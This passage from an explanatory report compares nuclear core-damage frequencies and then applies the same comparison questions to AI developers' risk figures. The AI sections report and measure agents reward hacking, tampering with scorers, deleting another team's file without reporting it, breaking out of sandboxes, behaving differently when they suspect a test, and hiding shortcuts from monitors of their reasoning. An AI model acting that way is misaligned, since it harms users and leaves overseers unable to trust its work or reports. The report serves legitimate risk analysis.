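|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Limit of 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Regulator | 20 times the limit |
| Mexico | Limit of 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Regulator | Twice the limit |
| Finland | Objective of 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Regulator | Misses the objective |
| Switzerland | Limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴, objective of 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Law | Within the limit, misses the objective |
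| Canada | Limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴, objective of 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Plant owners | Within the limit, misses the objective |
| Hungary | Limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ | Regulator | Within the limit |
| South Korea | Objective of 1 × 10⁻⁴ | Regulator | Meets the objective |
| Belgium, Germany, Spain | No number | | Nothing to compare |

A limit is normally a value that a plant must not exceed, and an objective is one that the plant's owner should aim for. The same number can be either. A CDF of 1 × 10⁻⁵ is an objective for existing plants in Finland, a limit for existing plants in Mexico, and a limit for new plants in both Finland and Hungary.

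Missing an objective can still have consequences. Swiss criteria allow a change that slightly raises a plant's risk only if the plant's average CDF is below 1 × 10⁻⁵. Plant A could keep running in Switzerland, but its owner could not use these criteria to justify such a change.

Plant owners, rather than the government, set the CDF targets for existing plants in the Czech Republic and Taiwan, as they do in Canada. Sweden's regulator sets no number, but each owner must choose and justify its own criteria, which range from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁴. Two Swedish plants could therefore both report 5 × 10⁻⁵, but only one might meet its owner's criterion.

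Gordon and colleagues nevertheless find "strong convergence" among countries, with typical criteria of about 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year for core damage and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for large releases. Their data support this for new plants. Of the 11 countries with a CDF target specifically for new plants, ten use 1 × 10⁻⁵, and the Netherlands uses 1 × 10⁻⁶. For existing plants, the most common value is 1 × 10⁻⁴, which is a limit or an objective in ten places.

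The convergence is also weaker than it looks from the numbers, because the figures differ in status and scope. Gordon and colleagues describe the French and Indian criteria as indicative, but their table lists India's figures, and France's figure for all hazards, as limits. Of the 20 countries and economies with a CDF target, only the Czech Republic, France and India have entries that state which accidents the target covers.

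Whether plant A meets the limit could depend on which accidents are counted. Its CDF covers all hazards and operating states, but accidents that start with internal events at full power account for only 4 × 10⁻⁶. If the plant were in Mexico and its owner counted only those accidents, the plant would be well within the limit.

The NRC intends the guidelines in Regulatory Guide 1.174 for comparison with the mean result of a study that covers all hazards and operating states. If the study leaves something out, the plant owner has to show that the omission does not matter, and the argument must be more convincing the closer the result is to the guideline.

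The United Kingdom has no CDF target. Its regulator uses targets for doses and deaths, each with a Basic Safety Level and a Basic Safety Objective. New facilities should at least meet the Basic Safety Level. Once a facility is below the Basic Safety Objective, the regulator generally does not seek further improvements.

| Risk to people off the site | Basic Safety Level, per year | Basic Safety Objective, per year | Calculated for |
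|---|---|---|---|
| An individual's death | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | The whole site |
| An accident causing 100 deaths | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | The whole site |
| An accident giving a dose above 1,000 millisieverts | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Each facility |

(The survey prints the doses in sieverts, which must be a misprint for millisieverts, since 10 sieverts is normally fatal.)

Comparing plant A's CDF with these targets would require a Level 3 study, and two of the three results would also depend on what else is on the site. The Netherlands has both a CDF limit and a limit on the frequency of accidents that kill *n* people, which is 10⁻³ ÷ *n*² per year where *n* is more than 10. For 100 deaths this gives 1 × 10⁻⁷, the same as the British objective, but the Dutch formula counts only deaths from the direct effects of high doses and leaves out later cancers.

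### One plant and another

Suppose a second plant, B, reports a CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a quarter of plant A's. Its study covers only internal events at full power, so the lower figure does not by itself show that plant B is safer. The following procedure makes the two figures as comparable as the published information allows.

1. Check that both studies count the same event. A frequency of core melt, or of severe core damage in a CANDU reactor, is not a CDF in the American sense. If the events differ and neither study gives a breakdown, stop here.
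2. Compare the proxies for core damage, together with the computer codes, because 1,800 °F in a simplified code can mean about the same as 2,200 °F in a detailed one.
3. List the hazards, operating states and radioactive sources that each study includes, and mark the ones they share.
4. Convert both figures to the same unit of time, and check whether they describe one reactor or a whole site.
5. Find out which emergency measures each study credits, such as portable pumps or venting.
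6. Check whether each figure is a mean, a median or a point estimate.
7. Add up the parts that both studies cover, and report everything else as unknown.

Siu and colleagues give readers of American CDF estimates the same advice about scope. Plant A's owner has published a breakdown, so the seventh step is possible.

| Part of plant A's CDF | Frequency, per year |
|---|---|
| Internal events at power | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
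| Fires inside the plant | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Floods inside the plant | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Earthquakes | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| High winds and external floods | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Accidents during shutdown | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Only the first row matches plant B's study. Using that row alone, plant A's frequency is 4 × 10⁻⁶ and plant B's is 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the order reverses.

A frequency can be separated into parts like this if the parts are means. The NRC notes that adding the mean results for different hazards and operating states is mathematically correct because they are independent. Medians do not add up this way. Even mean results may not be equally realistic, since analysts often treat the less important hazards more pessimistically. Plant A's fire figure could be too high for that reason, but this does not affect the matched comparison.

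The remaining steps can change the result again. Suppose plant B's figure is a median per year of continuous running, and the plant runs 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that both plants have bought portable pumps but only plant A's study credits them, and plant A's owner has published a second result that does not.

| Basis | Plant A, per year | Plant B, per year |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
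| Internal events at power only | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Also converted to calendar years | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Also converted to means | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Also without portable pumps | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

The conversion to a mean assumes a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is ten times its 5th, which makes the mean 1.28 times the median. If plant A's result has the same uncertainty and the errors are independent, the chance that plant B's true frequency is higher is about 52 percent. The two plants are therefore indistinguishable on the accidents that both studies cover.

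The other accidents make up most of plant A's total frequency, and nothing is known about them at plant B. Plant A's total is five times its frequency from internal events, and the same ratio would give plant B a total of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. At Biblis B, fires, floods, earthquakes and aircraft crashes added no more than 14 percent to the frequency from internal events, and a 14 percent addition would give plant B a total of 6.6 × 10⁻⁶. The first estimate is above plant A's total and the second is a third of it, so plant B's total should be treated as unknown.

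Sometimes even the full study gives no frequency for the missing part. In the 1990s, some American owners assessed earthquakes or fires with a "margins" method, and Siu and colleagues note that this method did not require a CDF. In an earthquake margins study, engineers show that the plant could survive shaking of a certain strength. This is useful evidence of safety, but a reader can't add it to a sum of frequencies.

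Readers can compare release frequencies by the same steps, but only if both studies list the size, timing and frequency of each release category. They can then apply one size threshold and one time limit to both plants. For the American definition of LERF, they also need to know how quickly people near each plant could leave.

### One plant before and after a change

Plant owners often need to know how much a modification would change the risk, so they calculate the CDF with and without it and subtract to get the difference, ΔCDF ("delta CDF"). According to Siu and colleagues, ΔCDF is less sensitive to many uncertainties than either CDF, because both calculations use the same model except where the modification applies.

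A simple formula shows why. Suppose a change affects only one sequence, by altering the probability *p* of one failure. Let *U* be the frequency of all other sequences and *F* the product of everything else in the affected one. Then

CDF = *U* + *F* × *p*

ΔCDF = *F* × (*p* after − *p* before)

An error in *U* changes both totals equally and disappears from the difference. An error in *F* does not disappear.

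The invented reactor in the first section had three sequences and a CDF of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per year. If its owner took the emergency generators out of service for longer, the probability that both fail would rise from 0.001 to 0.00108. The table shows the result under the original assumptions and three alternatives, the last of which is the first section's stricter definition of core damage.

| Assumption | CDF before | CDF after | ΔCDF |
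|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.50 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.58 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Small pipe breaks twice as frequent | 1.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.98 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Losses of grid power twice as frequent | 2.50 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.66 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Stricter definition of core damage | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The estimate for pipe breaks has no effect on the difference because the generators play no part in those accidents. The estimate for losses of grid power and the definition of core damage both affect the sequence that the owner wants to change.

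Regulatory Guide 1.174 sets out how the NRC uses these differences when an owner asks to change a plant's licensing basis.

| Increase in CDF, per year | Increase in LERF, per year | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers the change without requiring a calculated total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers it only if the owner can reasonably show that total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ and total LERF below 10⁻⁵ |
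| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Does not normally consider it |

Even for a very small increase, the NRC expects the owner to look for ways to reduce the risk if there are signs that the total is well above 10⁻⁴ for CDF or 10⁻⁵ for LERF.

Under the original assumptions, the generator change falls in the first row. Under the stricter definition of core damage, it falls in the second, and the owner would also have to show that the plant's total CDF is low enough. The definition can therefore affect how much evidence an owner needs, but it should rarely decide the outcome by itself, because the NRC treats the boundaries as approximate and reviews an application more closely as its results approach them.

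Other countries use different thresholds. An increase of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year would be acceptable under the Czech criteria if the plant's totals were low enough, but it would need detailed assessment in South Korea and would be 20 times the maximum in Switzerland and Slovenia. Hungary allows no increase in risk from plant changes.

The comparison can also fail when a change affects something the model leaves out. If an owner moved generator maintenance from periods of operation to periods of shutdown, a study of full-power accidents would show a lower CDF and omit the added risk during shutdown. The NRC therefore requires owners with partial studies to show that a change does not disproportionately affect the operating states their studies omit. Current PRAs cannot model some effects, and the NRC gives organizational performance as an example. Cutting the maintenance staff could therefore have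 a calculated ΔCDF of zero and still make the plant less safe.

The NRC expects owners to track the cumulative effect of small changes, because ten changes that each raised CDF by 9 × 10⁻⁷ would each fall in the first row of the table but would together raise it by 9 × 10⁻⁶. When one request combines several changes, a reduction in one kind of accident can hide an increase in another. The NRC does not let owners offset a higher risk from relatively likely events, such as broken steam generator tubes, with a lower risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes.

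When the containment is open during some shutdown work, the NRC considers its LERF guideline impractical. Owners may instead use a stricter CDF guideline, such as 10⁻⁵ per year. That equals the LERF benchmark, which makes sense because an open containment would do little to stop a release after core damage.

Results from different years are harder to compare, because analysts have usually revised the model in the meantime. The best solution is to apply the new model to the plant as it was in the earlier year, so that only the plant differs between the two results. If nobody has done this, other documents may explain the difference. For example, Siu and colleagues note that the NRC's reviews of American license renewal applications typically discuss why a plant's CDF differs from its 1990s estimate. Some of the estimates had risen since then.

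These calculations may soon matter more. Under the U.S. rule 10 CFR 50.59, owners can make some changes without NRC approval if the likelihood of accidents and equipment failures does not increase more than minimally. In July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed letting owners use numerical risk results to demonstrate this. When an owner approves its own change, no outside reviewer asks how a different definition would affect the result. Regulatory Guide 1.174 already has a safeguard for similar cases. Its guidelines are strict where owners approve their own changes, and an owner whose result exceeds them has to ask the NRC for approval.

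### What standards and peer review make uniform

Under Regulatory Guide 1.200, the NRC accepts a PRA as a basis for decisions if it follows the agency's positions, meets the ASME/ANS standard, and passes a peer review, in which independent analysts check it against that standard. According to the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395* (2022), a proposed revision of the guide, the agency's reviewers then do not have to examine the whole PRA in depth and can concentrate on key assumptions and on problems that the peer reviewers found.

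The standard helps with comparisons mainly by limiting what analysts may leave out. Under the rule described in *A Review of ASME/ANS PRA Standard 2022* (Jung, Jin and Kang, 2024), an analyst may drop an item that contributes less than 1 percent of its group, or less than 10⁻⁸ per year to CDF and 10⁻⁹ per year to LERF, as long as all the dropped items together make up no more than 5 percent of the group. Screening therefore causes little difference between two studies that follow this rule.

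Jung and colleagues point out, however, that the standard sets requirements but leaves the methods to separate guidance. Analysts can therefore meet the same requirements in different ways.

| Subject | What the standard makes uniform | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage | General definition, and a duty to specify and justify the limits | The proxy, its value and the computer code |
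| Minor contributors | Maximum share that analysts may discard | How to estimate the contributors |
| Scope | Full-power accidents from internal and external hazards | Shutdown, late releases and accidents at several reactors |
| Depth | Minimum requirements | Which of two levels of detail to meet |

The standard calls these levels of detail capability categories. It had three until the 2022 edition dropped the most demanding one, because the second already required realistic treatment of the important risks. The NRC considers the second category sufficient for most uses and accepts the first for some requirements in some applications. Two studies can therefore both meet the standard even if one treats a hazard in much less detail than the other.

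The 2022 revision also made some requirements more general. Jung and colleagues count 139 detailed requirements for fire studies, down from 169, although some of those removed were moved to other parts of the standard. Nine requirements on finding and tracing electrical cables became one, which calls for "a structured and systematic process". Jung and colleagues expect the simpler text to make the standard more efficient to use. It may also make fire results harder to compare, because the standard now specifies less of the method.

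Two studies may also use different editions of the standard. The NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)* list, updated in August 2025, gives Revision 3 of Regulatory Guide 1.200, from December 2020, as the latest version. That revision endorses the 2009 edition of the standard. In 2024 the two societies were still developing standards for Level 2 and Level 3 studies, for shutdown, and for sites with several reactors. As a result, American studies have a common standard for LERF but not for LRF.

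Peer review has a similar limit because reviewers can confirm that an analyst chose a proxy and justified it, but have no reason to object if the owner of a similar plant chose another. Outside the United States, analysts may also use the American standard without equally detailed guidance on applying it. According to Jung and colleagues, South Korea's regulatory documents lack detail on how to use the standard and interpret peer review results.

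Publishing the CDF under two common proxies, or the release frequency under two size thresholds, would help readers more than tighter definitions would. Readers could then choose the figure whose definition matches the other plant's. Regulatory Guide 1.174 already expects owners to show that reasonable alternative assumptions would not significantly change their conclusions, and owners could use the same kind of test to produce these figures.

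### Definitions compared with uncertainty

Some analysts would say that this matching is not worth the effort. Siu and colleagues report that some past PRAs treated the difference between core damage and core melt as unimportant, because a damaged core usually melts before anyone could realistically stop the accident. An NRC review of plant studies from the 1990s generally agreed, but noted that the difference can matter when a study credits systems that operate after the water drops below the top of the fuel. Siu and colleagues add that the definitions all describe actual or potential widespread fuel damage. The uncertainty in a CDF is also large, with the 95th percentile typically at least ten times the 5th.

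The sizes calculated in the earlier sections provide a check on this view. The last column of the table gives each difference as a percentage of a tenfold uncertainty range on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold difference would be 100 percent.

| Difference | Effect on the frequency | Share of a tenfold range |
|---|---|---|
| 2,200 °F instead of water below top of fuel, invented total CDF | 1.1-fold | 5% |
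| 1,800 °F instead of 2,600 °F, MAAP runs with two valves | 1.4-fold | 14% |
| 2,200 °F instead of water below top of fuel, Peach Bottom sequence with 3-hour repairs | 1.6-fold | 20% |
| 3 percent of iodine, cesium or tellurium instead of 10 percent of iodine, Sequoyah | 2.7-fold | 43% |
| Internal events at power instead of all accidents, plant A | 5-fold | 70% |
| With or without credit for emergency measures, Biblis B | 7-fold | 85% |
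| LRF above 100 TBq instead of American LERF, invented plant | 12-fold | 108% |
| All widespread overheating instead of severe core damage, invented CANDU plant | 20-fold | 130% |

In an ordinary light-water reactor, the choice of proxy for core damage usually makes little difference to the reported frequency, unless a few accidents with quick repairs dominate the result. For example, a reader can usually ignore the difference between an American study that used 2,200 °F and another that used 2,500 °F. Differences in scope, emergency measures and release definitions matter more, because they can move a frequency by as much as the whole uncertainty range.

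Matching definitions is useful even when the resulting differences in frequency are smaller than the uncertainty. Errors that two studies share, such as those from using the same failure records, partly cancel in a comparison, but a difference in scope or definition does not.

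## What this means for comparing AI risk figures across developers

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), also publish risk figures, and readers can ask the same questions about them as about two core damage frequencies. The models generate text and increasingly work as agents, which write code, run programs and use websites with little supervision. The figures are mostly ratings in words, thresholds that a model has or has not crossed, and percentages of test runs in which a model misbehaved, rather than accident frequencies per year.

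### Ratings in words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates each step of a long argument in words. One concern is misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that it has failed to notice severe and pervasive misalignment in its models. It considers catastrophic harm from such misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

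Readers cannot multiply these words as PRA analysts multiply probabilities. Suppose one reader takes them to mean a 1 percent chance of misalignment and a 20 percent chance that safeguards fail, while another takes them to mean 10 percent and 45 percent. If a misaligned model would always attempt harm, the first reader gets a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe and the second gets 4.5 percent, more than 22 times as high.

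A risk rating also depends on which safeguards the developer counts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, requires the company's reports to analyze the risk that remains after safeguards. A developer that rated the same model without safeguards could reasonably report a higher risk, as the German analysts reported a higher frequency for Biblis B without emergency measures than with them.

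### One threshold, three definitions

Developers also publish capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all set thresholds for AI that automates AI research, because such a model could speed up the development of every other dangerous ability. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

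| Developer | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress | Baseline for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could substitute for all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Progress at double the baseline rate, observed or expected, plausibly because of automated research | The expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI |
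| OpenAI, "Critical" level | An agent that outperforms human research scientists | One generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | A model could do the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | AI use has substantially accelerated progress | Historical rates |

OpenAI also had a lower level, "High", for a model as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant.

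Suppose the same AI system worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, tripled the pace of progress, and could replace every researcher at four times the cost of a human. It would cross both parts of Anthropic's threshold. It would not cross OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a fivefold speed-up or better-than-human research. It would also not meet Google DeepMind's cost condition, but it might meet the speed condition, depending on what "substantially" means.

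The baselines also matter. Anthropic's baseline is the fastest sustained period of progress before AI helped much. If progress ran at 1.5 units a year in that period and at 1 unit a year in 2024, a rate of 2.4 units a year would be 2.4 times the 2024 rate but only 1.6 times Anthropic's baseline. Anthropic also specifies that "double" refers to the rate of progress, not to researchers' productivity. If a normal year brings a 9-fold increase in computing power and efficiency combined, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold increase.

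Similar headings can even cover different events. Under "uncontrolled AI R&D", *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) examines how agents change for the worse as they add to their own memory and tools, not how fast they advance research.

Anthropic gave two different answers within two days about whether it had met its threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a technical document released with the model and dated November 9, 2026, the company wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). On November 10 it stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the company's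 research. Google DeepMind's wording required that AI had already accelerated progress, so an expectation would not have been enough.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had independently estimated Anthropic's acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's central estimate as about twice the rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If that range is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the true figure is about as likely to be below a doubling as above it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

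Anthropic has also revised its policy often. Versions 3.0 to 3.4 all took effect between February and July 2026, and the August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Two Anthropic statements about "the threshold" can therefore refer to different tests.

### One tester, twenty models

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its own public comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on its work without doing the job as intended. Twenty models attempted the same 25 scenarios, and the published score is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

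*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios in 11 simulated environments. Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

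| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

One tester applied one definition to the same tasks, so the first steps of the nuclear comparison procedure are already done. The highest rate is 78 times the lowest, far more than the uncertainty could explain. Smaller gaps are less certain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could easily be partly due to chance.

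Very different models can also have the same average score across scenarios. A model that cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4 percent, and so does a model that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. If half of a company's work resembles the bad scenario, the first model would cheat on about half of the company's tasks and the second on 4 percent. The same caution applied to the NRC's simulated accidents.

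Comparisons also depend on the unit being counted. Faisal writes that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of scenarios, but Gray Swan counts runs. A model that cheated in one of five runs of every scenario would cheat in 20 percent of runs and 100 percent of scenarios.

The ranking does not carry over to other hazards. In tests of prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads, Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a failure rate of 94.3 percent over 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, this would correspond to about 17 percent per attempt, so the same weakness would look about five times smaller if reported per attempt.

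A rate measured on a single agent also does not describe a team of agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and when the system had accepted the teammate's cheat, 94 percent copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

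Nuclear analysts would recognize this as a shared cause of failure, like one that disables both emergency generators. If two agents each cheat 2 percent of the time, independently, both cheat in 0.04 percent of cases. If one agent's cheating raises the other's chance of cheating to 44 percent, both cheat in 0.88 percent of cases, 22 times as often. A company that uses one agent to check another needs the figure that accounts for this dependence.

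Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a scenario is fair. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself under a conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Different testers, different rules

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also measures cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as any action outside a task's scope, or against its rules, that a model takes as a shortcut to its goal. The tasks are hacking exercises with set limits. AISI uses an AI monitor to check each run for attempts, and counts them whether or not they succeed. Because the monitor can miss cases, AISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

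Each model made 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The cheating rates were 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, a gap at least as large as the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview would occur by chance in about one in 70 comparisons of models with the same underlying cheating rate. The gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be chance.

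AISI reported 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, counting forbidden moves during hacking exercises, while Gray Swan reported 1.1 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, counting cheating on ordinary tasks. The newer model may well cheat less, but readers can't infer that, or an 11-fold reduction by OpenAI, from figures that measure different things.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule alone can change a result. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure. R&D World gives the results under three scoring rules.

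| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

The last figure is at least 24 times the first for the same model, whereas the invented plant's large release frequency was only 12 times its American LERF. METR did not consider any of the three results a robust measurement. It also reported that the model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

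A tester can avoid some disputes over what counts as cheating by building the cheat into the task. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted detectable shortcuts in a benchmark of coding and terminal tasks so software could record when an agent used one. This makes counts of their use reliable but may miss unplanted ones.

### One developer's own models

A developer can also compare its own successive models. In an invented example, a developer runs three models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and counts how often each uses credentials or files from outside it. The oldest does so in 40 percent of scenarios, the next in 4 percent and the newest in 3 percent.

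This is like comparing one plant before and after a change, because the developer, the event and the test stay the same. The fall from 40 to 3 percent would therefore be good evidence that the newest model behaves differently from the oldest in this sandbox. The difference between 3 and 4 percent could easily be due to chance. The rates could not be compared with another developer's, because its sandbox would have different weaknesses and its staff might count different actions.

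Anthropic researchers have raised a problem that also affects comparisons of their own models. Different models may fail on different versions of a test, so a low failure rate can mean that the testers have not found the version most likely to make that model fail.

The models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. The researchers saw signs of this recognition in some of their runs, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation in its August report that it may be more common than the company believes.

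A calculation with invented shares shows how much this could matter. Suppose model X suspects a test in 80 percent of scenarios and model Y in 20 percent, and that both behave perfectly whenever they do. If X breaks out in 3 percent of all scenarios and Y in 4 percent, their rates in the scenarios that they take to be real are

X: 3% ÷ 0.2 = 15%

Y: 4% ÷ 0.8 = 5%

The model with the lower test rate would then break out three times as often in real use. This is close to a worst case, because a model may act no differently when it suspects a test. To show whether suspicion changes behavior, testers would need to publish a separate rate for each of the two groups of scenarios.

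### A proxy that improved too much

Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and testers can read it to catch misbehavior. A penalty in training could make that reasoning an unreliable sign of misbehavior. In an invented example, a developer penalizes a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, then compares 100 runs from before the penalty with 100 from after it.

| Shortcuts in 100 runs | Before | After | Change |
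|---|---|---|---|
| Openly discussed | 40 | 16 | −60% |
| Taken without mention | 10 | 20 | +100% |
| Total | 50 | 36 | −28% |

Because training had acted directly on the proxy, someone who tracked only the open shortcuts would overestimate the improvement and miss the increase in the shortcuts that are hardest to catch. It is as if a plant's owner had reduced recorded overheating partly by damaging the thermometers.

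Even without such a penalty, written reasoning is a better proxy for some models than for others. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by Thaman that 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. A monitor reading only the reasoning could miss the other 28 percent. AISI found that models often did not reason about their cheating, and that Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote anything about the specific action. It also found that models, when questioned, described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

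### The nuclear questions applied

Stanford HAI, a university institute, advises policymakers to ask what a company claims about its AI, what it tested, and whether the two match. The nuclear procedure divides the second question into smaller ones, which the table applies to four of the figures above.

| Question | Invented sandbox rate | Gray Swan's cheating rate | AISI's cheating rate | Anthropic's research threshold |
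|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Agent escapes its limits | Agent cheats on an ordinary task | Agent tries to cheat on a hacking task | AI can replace research staff or doubles the pace of progress |
| Proxy | Use of outside files or credentials | Tampering, defeated goals, crossed boundaries | AI monitor flags a forbidden action | Company's judgment of its models and progress |
| Scope | One weakened sandbox | 25 scenarios in 11 environments | AISI's hacking exercises | The company's models and research |
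| Unit | Per scenario | Per run, averaged over scenarios | Per run | Yes or no |
| Safeguards credited | Sandbox weakened on purpose | Model's default behavior | None, because failed attempts count | None |
| Measured by | The developer | Gray Swan | AISI | Anthropic, with outside review |

No two columns match on more than one or two rows. Gray Swan's and AISI's rates come closest because both count cheating per run, but they cover different tasks and use different rules.

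Outside review, the last row of the table, does not always mean full independence. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. It did the work under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions. A PRA peer reviewer also works from documents the public may never see, but has an agreed standard to check them against.

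### Proposals to use probabilities

Several researchers want AI developers to adopt the nuclear approach more directly. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which assessors trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm in society, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and record their evidence and assumptions. They then combine the estimates in a report card. This would let readers compare the reasoning behind two ratings, although the probabilities would still come largely from judgment.

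Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to one hazard in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of cyberattacks, divided each attack into steps, and used experts' estimates to translate benchmark scores into changes in the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. The models are structured like event trees, but they use benchmark scores where a reactor analysis would use records of pump failures.

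*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends better probabilistic metrics and established risk management methods.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, recommend that companies first decide how much risk is too much and use the answer to help set capability thresholds. They would still base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates are unreliable. The NRC similarly derived its CDF and LERF benchmarks from health objectives.

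A developer could derive a limit on a test rate in the same way:

serious incidents per year = runs per year × share with cheating × share that monitors miss × share of missed cases that cause serious harm

Suppose a developer will accept one serious incident a year, its agents make 10 million runs a year, monitors miss a tenth of cheating, and one missed case in 1,000 causes serious harm. The highest acceptable cheating rate is

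1 ÷ (10,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.001) = 0.1 percent

Every model in the Gray Swan table would exceed this limit. With only 1 million runs a year, the limit would be 1 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra would meet it. All the inputs except the test rate are invented, and developers rarely publish the real values. Without those values, readers cannot estimate the number of incidents from a cheating rate.

### What the European code asks for

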